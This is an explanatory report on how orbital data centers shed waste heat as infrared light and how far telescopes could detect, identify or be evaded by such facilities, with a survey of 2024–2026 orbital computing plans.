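# Detecting Computation in Orbit and Beyond Earth from Its Radiator Heat

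## How computers in space shed heat, and how that heat looks from far away

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, whose main job is computing for users elsewhere. Companies and researchers have proposed many of them since 2024, mostly to run artificial intelligence on near-continuous sunlight. Like any computer, an orbital data center turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. In space it can lose that heat only as infrared light, the invisible light that warm objects give off, which a distant telescope can in principle detect. The heat is therefore part of the facility's signature, the traces that can be measured from outside, along with its size, mass, orbit and reflected sunlight.

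Several groups care how much the signature of a computer in space reveals. Astronomers worry about stray light in their images. Governments want to know what rivals put into orbit, and a government that wanted to limit or inspect large computing facilities would need to know whether an owner could move one off the planet and hide it. People who search for alien technology have asked much the same question about other civilizations. The answers all depend on the same physics, starting with what happens to a watt of power inside the machine.

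### From sunlight to infrared light

Sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun carries 1,361 watts per square meter, according to *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026). *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) assumes that solar cells convert 20 to 27 percent of this to electricity, which yields up to about 370 watts per square meter. Most of the remaining sunlight warms the cells and leaves as heat from the sunlit face of the array, without reaching a chip.

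The processors turn the electricity into heat as currents switch through their transistors. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for this heat, the Landauer limit, but present chips produce far more. The results leave by radio or laser, and Turyshev treats the power in those beams as negligible. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Orbital Data Centers Are Souped-Up Satellites*, Helmut Puchner of the chipmaker Infineon describes orbital data centers as "basically just burning energy and converting it into heat."

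That heat first flows into a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. A pump then moves the warmed coolant to a radiator, a panel that sheds heat by emitting infrared light. The International Space Station uses this method. According to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021), water loops inside the station collect heat from equipment, and heat exchangers pass it to ammonia loops outside the hull, which carry it through large radiator panels. The two main ammonia loops can shed 70 kilowatts together. A separate radiator, which cools power equipment, measures 3.12 by 13.6 meters, weighs 741 kilograms and sheds at most 14 kilowatts. Shedding one megawatt, the load of a small data center on the ground, would take about 70 of those radiators.

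*Thermal Design for Spaceflight* (Peabody, 2022), a NASA engineering course, explains that a spacecraft can reject waste heat only by radiation. On Earth, moving air and water also carry heat away from a machine by convection, and solid ground absorbs it by conduction. Both processes need matter in contact with the machine, and a spacecraft has none around it.

A spacecraft can avoid radiating some of its heat in two ways, but only temporarily. It can boil off a coolant and vent the vapor, but removing one megawatt this way would take more than 30 tonnes of water a day. It can also store heat by letting its own parts warm up. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 25-kilogram computing module drawing 5 kilowatts warms by 0.4 °C every second if it loses its cooling, and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute.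 A working computer therefore has to radiate heat about as fast as it produces it.

### How large the radiator must be

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface emits:

P = ε σ A T⁴

Here A is the emitting area and T is the temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero (300 K is 27 °C). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the power that a perfect emitter, called a black body, would emit at the same temperature. Emission rises steeply with temperature because T is raised to the fourth power. A radiator emits 1.85 times as much per square meter at 350 K as at 300 K.

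A real radiator also absorbs heat. In orbit near Earth this comes from direct sunlight, from sunlight that Earth reflects (25 to 35 percent of what arrives, in Peabody's figures) and from Earth's own infrared glow of 208 to 265 watts per square meter. If q stands for the heat that each square meter absorbs, the net form of the law is:

P = A (ε σ T⁴ − q)

Engineers keep q small by turning the panel away from the Sun and giving it a coating that reflects sunlight but emits infrared well. In its survey of thermal control for small satellites, NASA recommends white paint or silvered plastic tape. Both darken over the years and absorb more sunlight.

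Peabody gives an example of how much it matters which way a radiating surface faces. One side of a white-painted spacecraft, 1.5 by 0.75 meters, radiates about 410 watts. In full sun it also absorbs 329 watts, so it can shed only 81 watts of heat from the electronics. In shade it can shed the full 410 watts from them.

The table below gives the area needed to emit one megawatt of heat under three sets of assumptions. The middle column uses Turyshev's emissivity of 0.90 and a view factor of 0.85, which accounts for the spacecraft's structure blocking part of the panel's view of space. The last column subtracts 150 watts per square meter of absorbed heat, the allowance in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*.

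| Radiator temperature | Perfect emitter, nothing absorbed | Realistic surface, nothing absorbed | Realistic surface, 150 W/m² absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 2,180 m² | 2,850 m² | 4,970 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,180 m² | 1,540 m² | 2,000 m² |

Absorbed heat reduces the cooler radiator's net output by a much larger fraction, because that radiator emits less to begin with. These areas count emitting surface, so a panel that radiates from both faces needs only half the footprint. They are sized for one megawatt of total heat. Turyshev adds 25 percent for pumps, power conversion and other overhead, so a facility with one megawatt of processors needs 2,500 square meters at 350 K.

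A hotter radiator would be smaller still, but its temperature is limited by how hot the chips can run. Heat flows by itself only from warmer to cooler, so the temperature has to drop at each step from chip to package to coolant to radiator panel. Turyshev takes 300 to 400 K as the practical range for the radiator.

An outside observer detects more heat than the chips produce, because the radiator also emits the heat it has absorbed. Under the assumptions in the last column, a radiator that disposes of one megawatt of chip heat emits about 1.3 megawatts at 350 K and about 1.7 megawatts at 300 K. The solar array emits additional heat. In Gaalema and colleagues' design, each panel has solar cells on the front and the radiator on the back. The front reaches about 87 °C in an orbit 1,000 kilometers up, so by the Stefan–Boltzmann law it emits about 870 watts per square meter, compared with 392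 from the back. Less than a third of the infrared light leaving the panel therefore carries energy that passed through a chip.

An observer can also use the law to estimate a radiator's power from its size and temperature. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) compares the power and radiator size of a Starlink V2 mini, one of SpaceX's internet satellites. Shedding 40 kilowatts at 370 K should take about 38 square meters of surface, counting both sides, but the radiator appears two to three times smaller in pictures. The paper suggests that the solar cells may be less efficient than it assumed, or that part of the power goes into batteries during the day. Such estimates seem accurate only to within a factor of a few.

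### Why the glow peaks near 10 micrometers

Temperature also sets the color of the light. By Wien's law the wavelength at which a black body shines most strongly is inversely proportional to its temperature. UNLV's *Wien's law*, a University of Nevada reference page, gives the constant as 2,898 for wavelengths in micrometers (millionths of a meter):

peak wavelength = 2,898 / T

The Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, emits most strongly at 0.5 micrometers, in visible light. A radiator at 300 K emits most strongly at 9.7 micrometers, and one at 350 K does so at 8.3 micrometers. The peak is broad, and at 300 K about four-fifths of the energy falls between 7 and 31 micrometers, well inside the thermal infrared, which spans roughly 3 to 100 micrometers.

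Reflected sunlight is weak at wavelengths around 10 micrometers, so a telescope observing there records mostly an object's own heat. It can detect the object even in Earth's shadow, where a visible-light telescope finds nothing. Observers can therefore use the chips' temperature limit to choose which wavelengths to search. The heat is also a problem for infrared astronomers. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists the mid- and far-infrared among the bands that orbital data centers would pollute.

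### Orbits, distance and brightness

The glow's apparent brightness depends mostly on distance, and so on the orbit. The European Space Agency's *Spacecraft orbits* puts the bottom of low Earth orbit at 160 kilometers, where a satellite circles the planet in about 90 minutes. By convention, the region ends at 2,000 kilometers. Most proposals for orbital data centers favor a sun-synchronous orbit, a low orbit that passes near the poles and keeps the same orientation to the Sun all year. The agency's *Where and why we whizz around Earth* (2024) places it at 600 to 800 kilometers, though designers also consider higher versions. A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night is almost always in sunlight and needs little battery capacity.

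A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometers above the equator once a day, so it stays over one spot on the ground. Little of Earth's heat reaches it, so sunlight is usually the only outside heat source its designers have to consider. Farther out, a spacecraft can orbit the Sun, as the planets do. Astronomers measure its distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the average distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometers.

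Light spreads out as it travels. If a source emits a power P equally in all directions, then at a distance d that power covers a sphere of area 4πd², and each square meter receives:

F = P / (4πd²)

Under the inverse-square law, an observer ten times farther away receives a hundredth of the light. Peabody uses this law to derive the strength of sunlight at Earth. Each square meter of the Sun's surface emits about 63 million watts, and by the time that light reaches Earth it has thinned to 1,368 watts per square meter. A flat panel that radiates from both faces looks twice as bright face on as it would if it shone equally in all directions, and it almost vanishes edge on.

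Astronomers usually express brightness in janskys. One jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square meter per hertz, so it measures brightness at a given frequency rather than the total. A 300 K radiator's brightness peaks near 17 micrometers when measured per hertz, instead of near 10 when measured per micrometer. The next table applies the inverse-square law to one megawatt of waste heat from a 300 K radiator that emits equally in all directions. It leaves out absorbed heat and the solar array.

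| Location | Distance from observer | Total arriving (W/m²) | Brightness at 10 micrometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | 1,000 km | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 180,000 janskys |
| Geostationary orbit | 36,000 km | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 140 janskys |
| As far as the Moon | 384,000 km | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 janskys |
| Sun-centered orbit, 1 AU away | 150 million km | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 millionths of a jansky |

Between the first row and the last, the same machine fades by a factor of about 22 billion.

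### What limits a sensor

A detector aimed at a radiator always picks up some photons from other sources. At 10 micrometers, the air above a ground telescope glows, and so does the dust between the planets, which the Sun warms to temperatures not far below a radiator's. A sensor looking down at a low satellite has to distinguish a 300 K panel from the Earth behind it, which radiates like a body at about 250 K, while a sensor looking outward has cold deep space behind its target.

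The telescope's own heat also interferes, because a mirror at room temperature emits infrared light at the same wavelengths as the radiator it is meant to find. Cooling the mirror from 300 K to 120 K cuts its glow at 10 micrometers more than a thousandfold, which is why sensitive infrared telescopes are kept cold.

Longer exposures help, but slowly. If photons from the target arrive at a rate S and unwanted ones at a rate B, then after a time t the signal stands above the random noise by a factor of roughly:

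S t / √((S + B) t)

For a faint target, the background B is much larger than the signal S, and the signal-to-noise ratio grows only as the square root of the exposure time. Since S falls with the square of the distance, a target twice as far away needs 16 times the exposure to reach the same ratio. But an observer who does not know the target's path in advance cannot simply use a longer exposure, because the target moves. A low satellite crosses the sky in minutes, and an object in a Sun-centered orbit drifts against the stars.

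### Detection, identification and attribution

Finding a warm dot shows only that an object is there, which is called detection. Identification means determining what the object is and does, and attribution means determining whose it is.

An object's heat helps a good deal in identifying it. Brightness at two or more wavelengths gives the temperature, and if the distance is known, the observer can also work out the emitting area and total power. Shape is much harder to determine, because at 10 micrometers a telescope with a one-meter mirror cannot resolve details smaller than about 12 meters at 1,000 kilometers, or about 1,800 kilometers at 1 AU.

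Objects that aren't computing can also look like computers in space. Sunlight warms a dark rock at Earth's distance from the Sun to about 278 K, close to the temperature of a cool radiator, and a rock 30 meters across absorbs and re-emits about a megawatt. Astronomers call such look-alikes clutter. Even when an object is clearly a spacecraft, its heat may come from something other than computing, since most electrical equipment produces heat.

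Attributing an object to its owner takes evidence other than its heat, such as an orbit that leads back to a known launch, an entry in a public register or an intercepted radio signal. Attribution can come before anyone else knows what the object does, because a state can register a satellite as its own without truthfully disclosing its purpose. An infrared survey can also record an object as a dot for years before anyone suspects it is a machine.

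## The argument that nothing can hide in space

The fullest case that a warm machine in space cannot hide comes from science-fiction writers and their readers. The main source is Atomic Rockets, a website where Winchell Chung collects the physics that authors need to make their spacecraft plausible. In *Winchell Chung's Atomic Rockets* (2021), the reviewer James Nicoll recommends the site and treats stealth in space as the classic idea that it rules out. The game designer Ken Burnside made a similar argument in *The Hot Equations*, an essay on thermodynamics and space combat that was a 2015 finalist for the Hugo, a science-fiction award. Readers have proposed so many exceptions that the habit has inspired a joke called Nicoll's Law. As a commenter quotes it in *Applying Nicoll's Law* (2013), any online thread that starts by explaining why stealth in space is impossible soon turns into a list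 of schemes for achieving it.

The argument has four premises:

1. Machines make heat. Engines, electronics and life support all turn most of their power into it.
2. The heat must leave. A ship that keeps its heat eventually cooks, so it has to radiate.
3. The sky is cold. A warm ship stands out against deep space.
4. A full-sky search is quick. Burnside's estimate is four hours, according to participants in a 2016 Usenet thread, *James S.A. Corey's answer to There Aint No Stealth In Space*.

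If all four hold, an attacker's ship is visible for most of its voyage, and nobody can launch a surprise attack across the solar system.

### How far away a ship would be visible

The blog ToughSF wrote the best-known reply to the argument, *Stealth in Space is Possible* (2016), and it accepts the physics. It starts from the inverse-square law, solved for distance:

range = √(P / 4πS)

P is the waste heat in watts, and S is the faintest light the sensor can detect, in watts per square meter. The blog ToughSF estimates that a one-gigawatt rocket engine that wastes 30 percent of its power, or 300 megawatts, could be detected from 32.5 AU, most of the way to Pluto. A 500-tonne ship drifting with its engine off still has to shed 25 to 35 kilowatts, mostly absorbed sunlight, and ToughSF puts its detection range at 44 to 52 million kilometers.

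These figures depend heavily on the sensitivity, S. ToughSF states a value of 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square meter, but the formula reproduces its ranges only with 10⁻¹⁸. The table below uses both values and applies the same formula to two data centers.

| Source | Waste heat | Range if S = 10⁻¹⁷ W/m² | Range if S = 10⁻¹⁸ W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting ship | 35 kW | 0.11 AU | 0.35 AU |
| Small data center | 1 MW | 0.6 AU | 1.9 AU |
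| Rocket engine | 300 MW | 10 AU | 33 AU |
| Very large data center | 1 GW | 19 AU | 60 AU |

ToughSF calls such numbers upper limits, because the formula assumes that a fleet of sensors is pointed at the right spot for a long time. Its later post, *Permanent and Perfect Stealth in Space* (2018), adds that the real range depends on how far the signal rises above the background noise.

Measured telescope sensitivities give much shorter ranges. In *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space* (1989), the physicist David Hafemeister asked whether governments could verify a ban on nuclear reactors in Earth orbit. He calculated how far away the US Air Force's telescopes on Maui could detect the SP-100, a planned American reactor that would have shed 2.4 megawatts at 800 K. With a one-second exposure, the range was about 700,000 kilometers, nearly twice the distance to the Moon, if a signal just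 equal to the noise counts as a detection. ToughSF's formula, with S at 10⁻¹⁸ watts per square meter, gives 440 million kilometers for the same reactor, about 600 times farther. The Maui telescopes were warm and observed through the atmosphere, so they needed at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts per square meter in the band from 8 to 13 micrometers. Cold telescopes in space are far more sensitive, but they also have limits.

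The same Maui sensitivity would also be enough to detect a one-megawatt data center with 300 K radiators from about 700,000 kilometers away. The data center emits less than half as much heat as the SP-100, but nearly a third of its heat falls in the 8-to-13-micrometer band, compared with 17 percent for the hotter reactor.

### A data center instead of a warship

In a comment on *Better Science Fiction Through Real Science* (2019), Edward Gregson observes that most versions of the argument concern a ship that is accelerating or carries a crew. A data center has no crew and needs to fire an engine only for small corrections to its orbit. It therefore lacks the brightness that makes a rocket visible across the solar system.

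A computer in space also stays much warmer than a drifting ship. ToughSF's ship limits its heat by coasting for months between burns. A computer earns back its cost only while it runs, so its owner wants it to run at full power all the time. A computer drawing one megawatt for a year releases about 30 trillion joules of heat, roughly eight times what the 300-megawatt engine wastes in three and a half hours of thrust.

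Because a data center radiates heat steadily, including during every pass of a sensor, it also can't use one of the better tricks proposed for warships. In the Usenet thread, Mikkel Haaheim suggests that a ship could release its stored heat during 20-minute burns, so that a sensor returning to the same patch of sky every four hours would have only one chance in twelve of catching each burn.

### Storing the heat or switching off

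A ship might avoid detection for a while by storing its heat instead of radiating it. Melting ice is one of the most effective ways to store heat, because each kilogram absorbs 334 kilojoules as it melts without getting warmer. Hafemeister considered this method for a reactor that would power a weapon for 100 seconds and leave behind about 10¹¹ joules of heat. Absorbing that much heat would take about 300 tonnes of ice.

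A one-gigawatt data center would melt 3 tonnes of ice a second, or about 260,000 tonnes a day. A one-megawatt facility would melt 260 tonnes a day, or about 95,000 tonnes a year. The owner would then have to refreeze the ice, which would mean radiating the heat anyway.

Liquid hydrogen stores more heat per kilogram. ToughSF calculates that 135 tonnes of it, warmed from near absolute zero to room temperature, would absorb 567 billion joules. A one-megawatt computer produces that much heat in six and a half days, and a one-gigawatt computer produces it in nine and a half minutes. A warship with a reactor running at 2,000 K could let the hydrogen get much hotter, but heat will not flow from a chip into hydrogen hotter than the chip. Storage can help an object that has to stay cool for a short, critical period, but continuous computing has no such period.

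Switching off hides reactors better than it hides solar-powered computers. Hafemeister found that the SP-100's output would fall to 27 kilowatts about 20 hours after shutdown, and its radiators would cool to 270 K. The Maui telescopes could still detect the reactor at 100,000 kilometers, but they could no longer identify it by its heat, because ordinary satellites are about as warm.

A solar-powered data center might not dim when its chips stop running, because its array still absorbs the same sunlight. If nothing draws the electricity, the energy stays in the solar cells as heat and radiates from there. The radiators cool and the array warms, so the total heat emitted hardly changes unless the owner also turns the array away from the Sun. An observer who can tell the array's heat from the radiators' might notice the change, but only after the facility has stopped computing.

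### Sending the heat in one direction

A flat radiator is faint from the side, so its owner could try to keep it edge-on to observers. ToughSF finds that this works well against observers within about a degree of the panel's plane and very poorly against the rest. An observer 1 degree off the plane sees 1.7 percent of the panel's area, which cuts the detection range to about an eighth of its face-on value. At 30 degrees, the observer sees half the area, and the range falls by less than a third.

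A mirror around the radiator could confine the heat to a narrower beam, but the owner would then need a larger opening to get rid of the same amount of heat. No arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make a warm surface look brighter, per unit of apparent area, than the surface itself. Otherwise they could focus the light to heat something above the temperature of the source, and heat would flow from cold to hot without any work. Each square meter of opening can therefore send only a fixed amount of power in any given direction, so its total output falls when it sends light in fewer directions.

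For a beam that spreads by an angle θ on each side of its axis, the opening must be at least 1/sin²θ times the area of a flat panel radiating from one face at the same temperature. The last column of the next table compares the beam's brightness along its axis with that of an equally powerful source shining in all directions.

| Full width of beam | Smallest opening, relative to flat panel | Share of sky the beam covers | Brightness along the axis |
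|---|---|---|---|
| 180° (flat panel, one face) | 1 | 50% | 4 times |
| 90° | 2 | 15% | 8 times |
| 20° | 33 | 0.8% | 130 times |

A 20-degree beam therefore misses more than 99 percent of possible observers, but an observer inside it can detect the facility about 11 times farther away than if the heat radiated evenly in all directions. Real hardware would do worse than these minimums. For a reactor with a 90-degree beam, Hafemeister expected the satellite's cross-section to grow about tenfold, which would make it easy to see in visible light. He also expected satellites in higher orbits to cross the beam and detect the heat.

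Solar power makes hiding harder in a way that doesn't affect fictional warships, which run on reactors. The solar array has to face the Sun, and its front can emit more heat than the radiator does. Anyone on the sunward side can see the array, wherever the radiator points.

### Cold shields

Another proposal is to put a refrigerated screen between the ship and the observer. Halving the screen's temperature cuts the total infrared light it emits sixteenfold and, for a sensor equally sensitive to all wavelengths, cuts the detection range fourfold.

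The screen warms up unless something keeps removing heat from it, and a refrigerator needs power. Even a perfect one that moves heat Q from a cold temperature T₁ to a warmer radiator at T₂ must use at least this much work:

W = Q (T₂ − T₁) / T₁

Moving heat from a 100 K screen to a 300 K radiator takes at least two watts of work for each watt removed. The white-painted surface in Peabody's example absorbs about 290 watts per square meter in full sun. Holding it at 100 K would take at least 580 watts per square meter, which is more power than 1.5 square meters of solar array can supply. The radiator would have to shed those 580 watts as well as the 290 watts of absorbed heat.

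Generating the extra power produces still more heat. In the Physics Forums thread *How far could we detect a rocket in space*, GTOM quotes Atomic Rockets' figure of four watts of waste heat for every watt generated. That matches a power plant with 20 percent efficiency and is also about right for solar cells.

A screen in permanent shade absorbs much less heat and needs much less cooling, and very cold operation gets easier farther from the Sun. But the machine must still release its own heat from the unscreened side. As Gregson notes, critics of the idea point out that this side is visible from a good part of the sky.

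Coatings can change the wavelengths at which a spacecraft radiates heat without changing the amount. Nanowerk (2025) describes a film from Zhejiang University that suppresses a spacecraft's emission between 8 and 13 micrometers, a band that ground telescopes use, and releases the heat between 13 and 25 micrometers. A telescope above the atmosphere can observe that second band too.

### Behind a planet, on an asteroid or near the Sun

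A large body can block the view completely. A satellite 500 kilometers above Earth can spend 38 percent of its orbit, about 36 minutes, behind the planet if the distant observer lies in the plane of the orbit. Burnside thought this hardly mattered, since Earth's edge would hide a ship in low orbit for about 15 minutes at most. *About The Hot Equations* (Will's Commonplace Book, 2015) replies that an observer on Mars would lose sight of the ship for almost half of each orbit, which is somewhat too high but closer to the calculated figure.

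Passing behind Earth could conceal a short engine burn, but it does little to hide a computer that runs all day, because the satellite comes back into view every 95 minutes. A satellite in an orbit that favors solar power is almost always in sunlight, so it is also almost always in view from the direction of the Sun.

A computer could more plausibly hide on or inside an asteroid, because the rock's own heat could mask the computer's. A dark asteroid one kilometer across, at Earth's distance from the Sun, absorbs and re-emits about one gigawatt. A one-megawatt computer that spread its heat evenly over the surface would raise the total by a tenth of a percent and the temperature by less than 0.1 K. That heat would still have to escape, but no one could recognize it without knowing the asteroid's size and reflectivity almost perfectly. A one-gigawatt computer would nearly double the output and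 warm the surface by about 50 K. Even with evenly spread heat, an asteroid can therefore mask a computer only if the computer's power is small compared with that of the sunlight falling on the rock. Heat also spreads slowly through rock, so in practice a facility might leave a warm patch.

The Sun's glare can hide objects that aren't designed to avoid detection. GTOM cites the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, which approached undetected from the Sun's direction. It was about 20 meters across. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a dark rock of that size gives off about 400 kilowatts of heat, as much as a modest orbital data center.

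A telescope that has to stay 45 degrees away from the Sun cannot search about 15 percent of the sky. Most objects eventually move out of that region. But an object that orbits the Sun at less than 0.7 AU never appears more than 45 degrees from it as seen from Earth, so a telescope near Earth with that limit would never find it. A telescope closer to the Sun and looking outward could see the same object against a dark sky.

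### Decoys and disguises

Decoys for an accelerating warship are expensive because a convincing one needs an exhaust as bright as the ship's and about the same mass. A lighter decoy would accelerate faster under the same thrust, so observers could tell it from the ship.

Decoys for a data center could be cheap because sunlight supplies the heat. A dark sheet of about 735 square meters facing the Sun absorbs and re-emits one megawatt. Its motion would eventually reveal that it is a decoy, because sunlight also pushes on whatever absorbs it. In an orbit around the Sun, a 100-kilogram sheet of that size would drift about 125 kilometers in a day from the path it would follow under gravity alone. A 50-tonne object with the same area would drift about 250 meters. Tracking over time can therefore separate a light decoy from a heavy machine, unless the owner pays to launch heavier decoys. Splitting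 the facility into many small units leaves the total heat the same but makes each unit fainter and harder to tell from clutter.

An owner could also leave the machine in plain view and misdescribe it. Tropedia's *Stealth in Space*, a wiki article on how fiction handles the problem, lists posing as an innocent ship as one option. Haaheim considers this the real purpose of stealth. He compares it to a stealth aircraft whose radar echo is about as strong as a bird's, so that operators or their software ignore it. He thinks proponents of the argument confuse being detected with being noticed. ToughSF's *Stealth in Space is Possible IV* (2016) similarly describes detection as a scale from a vague warm spot to full identification.

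### How many sensors, and whether anyone looks

These objections don't affect the first two premises, which rest on physics. The cold sky is also a physical fact, but it helps only a sensor that points away from Earth. Hafemeister judged that a sensor in geostationary orbit would have difficulty picking out a reactor against the Earth below, although satellites there already detected the 100-megawatt plumes of rising missiles.

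The four-hour search time depends on the equipment. Burnside's scheme uses 350-megapixel images that each cover 100 square degrees. The whole sky is about 41,000 square degrees, so one camera would need some 410 images and could spend about 35 seconds on each. The long detection ranges assume much longer exposures. Against a steady background, a 35-second exposure is about ten times less sensitive than an hour's, which shortens the range by a factor of three. Searching the whole sky quickly at very long range therefore takes more telescopes. One participant in the Usenet thread proposes adding them, spending a hundred times as much to finish in 144 seconds.

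Haaheim objects that such images are also too coarse. He puts each pixel at 35 kilometers across at 1 AU, but Burnside's numbers give about 1,400 kilometers. At that scale a spacecraft is a single dot, and tracking it requires matching dots from one scan to the next.

Real searches have been slower. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a visible-light survey camera in California, images 47 square degrees at a time and needs three nights to cover the sky, according to Caltech's *Zwicky Transient Facility Opens Its Eyes to the Volatile Cosmos*. Voyager 1's 22-watt radio transmitter, which defenders of the argument often cite, is detectable from beyond the planets, but the spacecraft aims its dish at Earth and its operators know where to look. A participant in GTOM's thread estimates that the Green Bank radio telescope in West Virginia would take almost a year to search the whole sky at four seconds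 per patch.

Detecting a data center is less urgent than detecting a warship. Defenders have to spot an attacking fleet before it arrives, but searchers would have ten years to find a data center that runs that long. For low orbits, where sensors are already plentiful, Breaking Defense's *Hide and seek* (2024) reports that experts consider it practically impossible to hide something forever, though temporary gaps remain.

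Farther out, there are far fewer sensors. Another participant in GTOM's thread notes that Atomic Rockets assumes a civilization rich enough to scatter huge numbers of observation satellites across the solar system, and that we have very few now. Even a sensor in the right place may not be enough. *Stealth space*, a thread on a space-combat game's forum, cites the asteroid 2010 TK7, which is about 300 meters wide and emits about 70 megawatts. NASA's WISE telescope had been mapping the whole sky in infrared for months before anyone recognized the asteroid. Another forum member attributed the delay to the computing power available to sift the images.

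## Orbital data centers from 2024 to 2026: who plans what, and how large

Only small computers have flown in orbit so far, but companies have published plans for much larger ones. In November 2026 the United States authorized the first constellation of orbital data centers. The sizes, powers and orbits in these plans show what an observer might have to look for.

### The first plans: large structures assembled in space

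Lumen Orbit, a startup in Washington State that now calls itself Starcloud, began promoting orbital data centers in 2024. In a white paper that September, it proposed a single five-gigawatt facility with solar and cooling panels about four kilometers on each side. In full sun, those 16 square kilometers would receive about 22 gigawatts, which solar cells with 23 percent efficiency would convert into the planned five gigawatts of electricity. The company calculated that each square meter of radiator panel would shed a net 633 watts at 20 °C, counting both faces. At that rate, shedding five gigawatts would take about eight square kilometers of radiator.

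Europe's plan was smaller. The satellite maker Thales Alenia Space led a study for the European Commission called ASCEND, which reported its results in June 2024. The project aimed to cut the carbon emissions of data centers and keep European data under European control. Each module would fit on one rocket, have a surface area of 6,300 square meters, and orbit about 1,400 kilometers up. Thirteen modules would provide 10 megawatts in 2036, and 1,300 would provide a gigawatt by 2050. The study concluded that the project would reduce emissions only if Europe built a launcher that emitted a tenth as much over its life cycle as existing launchers.

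### What has flown

In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation. Together they can perform about five quadrillion operations a second, roughly as many as two or three of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips at low precision. The satellites process images and other data in orbit so that they have to send less to the ground. The developers plan about 2,800 satellites.

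Starcloud launched a single H100 in November 2025, on a 60-kilogram satellite about the size of a small refrigerator. The company used the chip to run Gemma, a language model from Google, and to train a very small model on the works of Shakespeare. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. A one-square-meter panel at room temperature can radiate that much from its two faces if it absorbs little heat from outside.

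### Google's clusters of satellites

Google announced Project Suncatcher in the same month. Modern AI systems split their work among many chips that constantly exchange data, which is difficult when the chips are on separate satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas et al., 2025) proposes flying the satellites close together and connecting them with lasers. Laser light spreads as it travels, so shorter links deliver more power to the receiver and can carry more data. The paper's example cluster has 81 satellites within a circle one kilometer in radius, at an altitude of about 650 kilometers, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart.

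The same team exposed one of Google's AI chips to a proton beam to imitate radiation in orbit. The chip's memory, its most sensitive part, began to show irregularities at nearly three times the dose the team expected over a five-year mission. Google plans to fly two prototype satellites with the imaging company Planet by early 2027, and it reached a launch deal for the project in November 2026.

### SpaceX's plan for a million satellites

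On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite operators' radio use in the United States, to approve up to one million data center satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the requested altitudes as 500 to 2,000 kilometers. SpaceX called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization," one that can use all the power of its star. A million satellites averaging 120 kilowatts each would use 120 gigawatts, about one part in three quadrillion of the Sun's output.

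SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) includes a representative layout of 998,240 satellites. About half would follow sun-synchronous orbits, at altitudes of 707 to 744 and 967 to 1,002 kilometers. The other half would follow orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, at 686 to 718 and 946 to 978 kilometers. These satellites would spend roughly 20 to 35 percent of each orbit in Earth's shadow, so they would need large batteries or have to compute less in the dark. SpaceX plans different versions of the hardware for different orbits.

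SpaceX calls its first design AI1 and has described it in some detail since June 2026, when it also named the constellation (Wall, *Another 'Star' is born*, 2026). According to SpaceX's *Starmind* page, AI1 is 70 meters across and 20 meters tall. Its computers draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. TechSpot (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, compared this power draw to that of one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which draws 140 kilowatts.

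SpaceX promises 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies a mass of about two tonnes. Quartz (2026) reports solar panels rated at 150 kilowatts in total and 250 watts per square meter, which implies an array of 600 square meters. The panels' rating exceeds the computers' average draw by 30 kilowatts, which leaves the same 25 percent allowance for pumps, power conversion and everything else that Turyshev uses.

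Later figures are larger. In October 2026 Musk said each Star Mind satellite's solar arrays would produce more than 250 kilowatts, about 20 percent more than the International Space Station's. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, a Russian news report on that statement, also lists a span of more than 75 meters, an average power of 160 to 210 kilowatts, and a peak of about 250 kilowatts with help from batteries. At 250 watts per square meter, a 250-kilowatt array would cover 1,000 square meters.

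The radiator may also have to grow. Space Daily's *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (2026) puts it at up to 110 square meters. If that is the area of the panels and both faces radiate, the panels would run at 83 °C for 120 kilowatts under the realistic assumptions used earlier, including 150 watts per square meter of absorbed heat. They would reach 104 °C at 160 kilowatts and 126 °C at 210 kilowatts, the top of Turyshev's practical range. If the 110 square meters already counts both faces, the panels would have to run at 138 °C even at the original 120 kilowatts.

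NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that links 72 AI processors so that they work as one machine. Nvidia designed the rack to run on coolant supplied at 45 °C on the ground. Radiator panels at that temperature would need an area of about 200 square meters to shed 120 kilowatts from both faces, nearly twice the reported area. A satellite with smaller panels would need either chips that tolerate hotter coolant or a heat pump, which would use extra power to raise the temperature of the heat before it reaches the radiator.

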